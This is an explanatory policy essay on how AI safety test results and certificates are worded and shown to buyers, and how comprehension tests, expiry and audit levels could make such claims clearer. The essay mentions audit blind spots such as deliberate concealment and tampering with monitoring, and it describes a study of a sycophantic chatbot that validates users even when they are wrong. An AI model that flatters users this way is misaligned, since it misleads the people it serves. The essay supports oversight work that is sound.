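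The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start of the high-risk rules for the stand-alone uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, the CE mark on a medical device sold in December 2026 does not yet certify that its AI meets the Act's high-risk requirements. The device has the mark because of older rules, and the mark will look the same once the new requirements apply.

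### Certificates for companies and grades for products

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks whether it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits, and specifies which parts of the organisation it covers. ISO writes the standard but does not issue the certificates.

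Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The certificate is evidence that the company has a system for managing risks, which a business choosing a supplier may reasonably value. It does not certify that a particular Claude model gives correct answers, resists misuse or is below a risk threshold. A well-run company can release a dangerous model, and a certificate for one part of a company is little evidence about another. The phrase "ISO-certified AI" is misleading because it implies that the product was certified rather than the organisation.

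Ratings for the public cover different things. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rates AI products by their risks to children and teenagers. In September 2025 it rated the versions of Google's Gemini for under-13s and teenagers "High Risk". The rating is useful to parents, but it has almost nothing to do with Google's thresholds for weapons, and an adult using Gemini for spreadsheets could easily read too much into it.

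The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an index in which a panel of experts grades whole companies. The highest overall grade in its July 2025 edition was a C+, for Anthropic. The overall grades don't show that companies did worst on their plans to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, where none scored above a D.

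## Proposals for wording and showing AI evaluation results

A buyer comparing AI products today may come across a CE mark, an ISO certificate, a "High Risk" rating and a C+ grade for the company, each covering something different. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed clearer ways to show such results, from having no public mark to using a panel like the one on food packets. None of these proposals is based on a test of how readers interpret the proposed format.

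### No public mark

The UK AI Security Institute publishes results without turning them into a mark. It considers the science too young for an outside evaluation to certify that a system is safe. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute intended its tests as early warning signs. A warning needs much less evidence than a certificate, because one serious failure is enough to justify a warning, while even a long run of passes cannot prove that the next attempt to misuse the system will fail.

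In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise an objection that better science would not remove. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The same persuasive email, for example, could be useful to a charity and to a phisher. Traditional safety engineers also judge a product in its setting. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out that these engineers assess a self-driving car for a particular road layout and speed limit, while safety work on the most advanced models usually does not specify how the model will be used.

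A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. This argument supports making a narrow statement about a model, but hardly justifies calling the model "safe".

Without a mark, developers will still call their products safe. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to this problem. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, they discount every claim, and a company that spends money on safety cannot earn it back. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks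 as good.

The UK government has considered checking the assessors instead of the products. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* describes one option, which is to certify particular methods an assessor uses, such as a bias audit. This would help a buyer choose an assessor. But a developer could print "tested by a certified process" on its product, and customers could easily mistake that for a certificate for the AI.

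### A single pass mark

Shoppers can use a pass mark in a second, and a large customer can require one in a contract. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how firms protect customer data, became almost compulsory once corporate customers refused to buy without it, and they hope independent certification of AI will spread the same way. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to try out independent organisations that check whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

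In a comparison of ten existing schemes, only the Digital Trust Label was rated a strong signal to the market. But a signal can be strong because people misunderstand it, and many respondents in the Swiss survey seemed to misunderstand this label.

A pass mark works best for a question with a yes-or-no answer. Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* depends on whether a developer had the right to use all its training data, because the data were licensed, out of copyright or owned by the developer. An assessor can check that against records. But the name "Fairly Trained" could suggest that the model treats people fairly, which the certificate does not cover. The organisation also certifies individual models inside a product. As Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains, an image generator might combine three models trained on different data. A certificate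 for one of them, like a UL component mark, covers only that part, but customers could take it to cover the whole product.

General safety has no yes-or-no answer. Certification depends on objective standards, as Arai and Jankovic point out in *Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*, and many of those do not exist yet for AI. Even with a standard, the assessor needs a test that measures the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such tests notoriously difficult to build.

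### Grades and levels of assurance

Papakonstantinou and colleagues favour several tiers over a single pass. They worry that companies aim only for a minimum standard, so they would reserve the higher tiers for systems with evidence that they benefit the people they serve. One of their models is LEED, a four-level rating scheme for green buildings. A building can earn a LEED certificate without doing perfectly on any one criterion.

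That flexibility is harmless when good insulation makes up for mediocre plumbing, but it would be much less so if an AI system's excellent privacy made up for weak protection against misuse. Basing the grade on the worst score would prevent this, but readers still could not tell which property had lowered it. A proposal called Neural Seal, in *AI Safety Entrepreneurship White Paper*, would go further by combining how much AI a product uses, how risky it is and how closely people oversee it into one grade from A to D.

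Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit instead of the AI.

| Level | What the auditor does | Estimated cost | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spends weeks to a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
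| 2 | Spends months reading internal documents, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests | $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Monitors the company for years, with access to everything | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Checks continuously for active deception, including by inspecting hardware | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

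They recommend Level 1 for advanced AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible.

Officials could use these levels to judge how far to rely on an audit, which they can't do with current wording such as "external testing". But people who are used to star ratings will probably take a higher level to mean a safer product. An auditor can be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor, and that company could still advertise a "Level 3 audit". Publishers could reduce this risk by always printing the audit's conclusion with the level.

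Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI, the institute that led this work. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders. Two of the paper's authors work at that company, which insures AI systems and stands to gain from more audits. AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not aim to sell audits.

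### A short panel with a second layer

An information panel can state the scope of an evaluation, which a mark or grade leaves out. Art and Tech's *AI Safety Risk Label, V2.0* gives the example of someone choosing a device to manage her mother's medicines with the help of a panel like the nutrition facts on food. Brundage and colleagues want a public summary of each audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. *AI Risk Manifests* proposes making such labels machine-readable so that software could check them too.

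Companies have good reasons to leave the most useful rows blank. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a developer who documents a weakness gives competitors, regulators and potential litigants a guide to it, while a rival who keeps quiet avoids that risk. A voluntary panel will therefore tend to show mostly favourable facts. A regulator, an app store or a large customer could prevent this by fixing the rows in advance and requiring "not tested" wherever there is no result. Someone would then have to choose the rows, and experts do not agree on the main risks.

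### Warnings only where something is wrong

Chrome now relies on warnings about unencrypted pages. Legislators in California and New York have considered warnings for AI chatbots, especially to protect children. A warning cannot make the product carrying it look safer than it is, but it can make products without warnings look as though somebody has checked them, as happened with unmarked headlines.

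Warnings may also do little for the people who read them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot told to take their side. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI. A third group's banner added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw all of this plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

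Merely identifying the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their belief that it was objective by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These warnings did not significantly reduce people's conviction that they had been in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

The contrast in the paper's title is less certain than it sounds. The stronger warnings reduced people's conviction by 0.08 and 0.09. These reductions were not statistically significant, but they were close in size to some of the effects on perception that were. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would matter, and their data cannot exclude reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. The warnings were clearly not a strong remedy, but they may have helped a little.

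### Rewriting "passed safety testing"

Of these formats, a factual panel with a short public line fits the drug-label evidence best, because it can name what nobody checked. Suppose that the developer of Marlow 4.1, an invented AI assistant, advertises that it has "passed safety testing". A certificate might cover a system, one component, a development process or a whole organisation, as CSIRO's *RAI Certification* notes, and the advertisement does not specify any of them. After some enquiries, the claim turns out to mean this:

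> Fenbridge Labs, hired by the developer, spent three weeks in October 2026 trying to get Marlow 4.1, with its normal safeguards on, to help break into computer systems. Fenbridge got usable help in 12 of 200 attempts, below the limit of 20 that the developer had set beforehand. Fenbridge did not test whether Marlow's answers are correct, how it handles personal data or whether it helps with other crimes. The result expires on 30 April 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use.

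"Passed" therefore meant that Marlow helped with hacking no more often than its own developer had decided to allow. The public line could be:

> In October 2026, testers hired by the maker of Marlow 4.1 got it to help with hacking in 12 of 200 tries. They did not check whether its answers are correct.

The second half follows drug labels, where telling readers that a benefit was unknown improved comprehension. It names only the gap most likely to matter to someone using an assistant, because readers might skip a longer list, but this choice is untested. The count comes from drug leaflets and has been partly tested on AI, where people used accuracy scores to avoid bad systems. The proposal follows Chrome in leaving out a tick or shield. Leaving out the words "passed" and "safe" is untested.

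A buyer or official would get a fuller panel.

| Row | Entry for Marlow 4.1 | Status of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone get usable help breaking into computer systems? | Borrowed from audit reports, where explaining the scope left the gap open |
| Version | Public app, October 2026, normal safeguards on; not the version sold to businesses | Untested |
| Tester | Fenbridge Labs, paid by the developer, which could correct facts but not change conclusions | Tested on AI for trust, not for comprehension |
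| Depth | Three weeks; Fenbridge took the developer's word that customers get the same version | Untested |
| Result | Usable help in 12 of 200 attempts; developer's limit was 20 | Tested on AI with simpler scores |
| Limits | An attacker can keep trying and reuse whatever works, so 6% is not an attacker's chance of success | Untested |
| Not tested | Accuracy, privacy, bias, other crimes, use inside other companies' products | Borrowed from drug labels |
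| Lapses | 30 April 2027, or when the model, safeguards or tools change | Untested |
| More detail | Link to Fenbridge's report and the current status | Borrowed from labels for connected devices |

The tester's row should give the tester's name, what it did and what kind of organisation it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, outside assessors sometimes check a developer's conclusions by a different method and sometimes only add expertise that the developer lacks. "Independent testing" could describe either. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, found that consumers approved most of government as a certifier of AI, and of non-profits more than for-profit firms. A commercial laboratory might therefore prefer a vaguer description of itself.

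If Fenbridge had failed in all 200 attempts, the line should say "did not get help in 200 tries". "Cannot help with hacking" would be too strong, because even if the attempts were a fair sample of what attackers do, no successes in 200 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. Brundage and colleagues give a sample Level 1 conclusion that "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This wording is careful, but a hurried reader could miss that "reliably" and "novel" leave room for occasional help, or for help with familiar attacks.

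### A comprehension test

In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit advised AI certifiers to translate their jargon and explore the language consumers use. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) requires an assurance method to come with evidence that it is usable and effective. For a label, that evidence should include what people think the label covers, because they may like wording that misleads them.

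A test of the new Marlow line could randomly show each participant one of three wordings on a picture of a product page: "passed safety testing", the first half of the line, or the whole line. Comparing the last two would isolate the effect of naming the gap. With the wording still in view, participants would answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to questions such as these.

| Question | What a "yes" would indicate |
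|---|---|
| Did the testers check whether Marlow helps with hacking? | Correct understanding of the new line |
| Did Marlow ever help with hacking in the tests? | Correct understanding of the new line |
| Did they check whether its answers are correct? | Overreading: wrong property |
| Did they check a bank's chatbot that uses Marlow? | Overreading: wrong object |
| Did they check the version that comes out next month? | Overreading: wrong time |
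| Did they check whether the company treats its staff well? | A halo effect, or guessing |

Researchers should count only "yes" as overreading in the last four rows. Someone who has read just "passed safety testing" should answer "can't tell", while someone who has read the whole line can answer "no" to the question about correct answers. The first two rows show whether a wording reduces overreading only by making people doubt everything.

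The researchers should choose one main measure before they start, such as the share of people who wrongly believe that the testers checked Marlow's answers. Suppose that half of those who see the old claim believe this, and that the new line would reduce the share to 40%. The number of people needed for each wording is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.4. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the wordings do not differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives 385, and a slightly more cautious version gives 388, so about 390 people per wording is a sensible target. Three wordings would need about 1,170.

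Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 2,800 people to get 2,610 usable responses. With a similar loss, a test here would need to recruit about 420 people per wording. Comparing two new wordings with the old one also creates two chances of a false positive. Halving the 5% significance threshold for each comparison would correct for this and raise the target to about 470. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would take nearly 1,570 people per wording, so finding no improvement in a small study would be weak evidence that there was none.

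The test should also ask participants to make a decision, because the warning study suggests that people can change their opinion of an AI and still follow its suggestions. Participants could say whether they would act on Marlow's advice about a medicine without checking it elsewhere. They could then explain the test result to a friend in one sentence, which would show whether they keep the "they did not check" part.

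Few researchers could recruit 390 procurement officials to test the fuller panel, but interviews with 20 would still be useful. If one official in ten misread a row in the same way, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 would make that mistake.

### Expiry and withdrawal

An AI label can go out of date even if the model stays the same. A developer may loosen a filter, connect the model to a new tool or send some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that it can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. The Marlow result therefore lapses when the model's safeguards or tools change, not only when its version number does.

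One proposal is "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, and the auditor flags or downgrades it when one of them changes materially. This is difficult because there is no consensus on what counts as material. A label might lapse every few days if every change counted, while a developer allowed to decide could call almost any change minor. A fixed end date limits the damage from changes that nobody reports, though the six months or so in the Marlow example is a guess.

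Frequent releases also make outside testing expensive. If a developer released a model every ten weeks, the interval between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, five audits a year at the estimated Level 1 prices would cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. If each audit took three weeks and began on release day, the developer's current model would have no valid label 30% of the time. Testing before release would close that gap, but the developer would have to give auditors early access and perhaps delay the launch.

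A cheaper option is to rerun the same 200 attempts automatically after each change and publish the result as provisional. This works only if the developer has not trained the model on those attempts. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests, which could later reveal whether a developer had broken the promise.

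Developers have little reason to report changes that would make them lose a label, so at Level 2 auditors would compare statistical signatures of the model they tested with those of the model customers use. This could reveal a substituted model, but changes to filters or tools would need separate monitoring.

Removing a lapsed label is risky because people often fail to notice that a signal has disappeared. The product page could instead display "Test out of date: Marlow has changed since October 2026". A lapse does not mean that anyone has found a danger, so a result found to be wrong needs different wording, such as "Withdrawn: the testers found an error in this result". Both wordings are untested and should go through the same comprehension test.

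The issuer should keep the current status on its own site, since a developer can copy a badge and keep displaying it after the status changes. Even then, an official who filed the panel when her department bought Marlow has no reason to check the status again. The purchase contract could require the developer to tell her within a week of any change that makes the result lapse.
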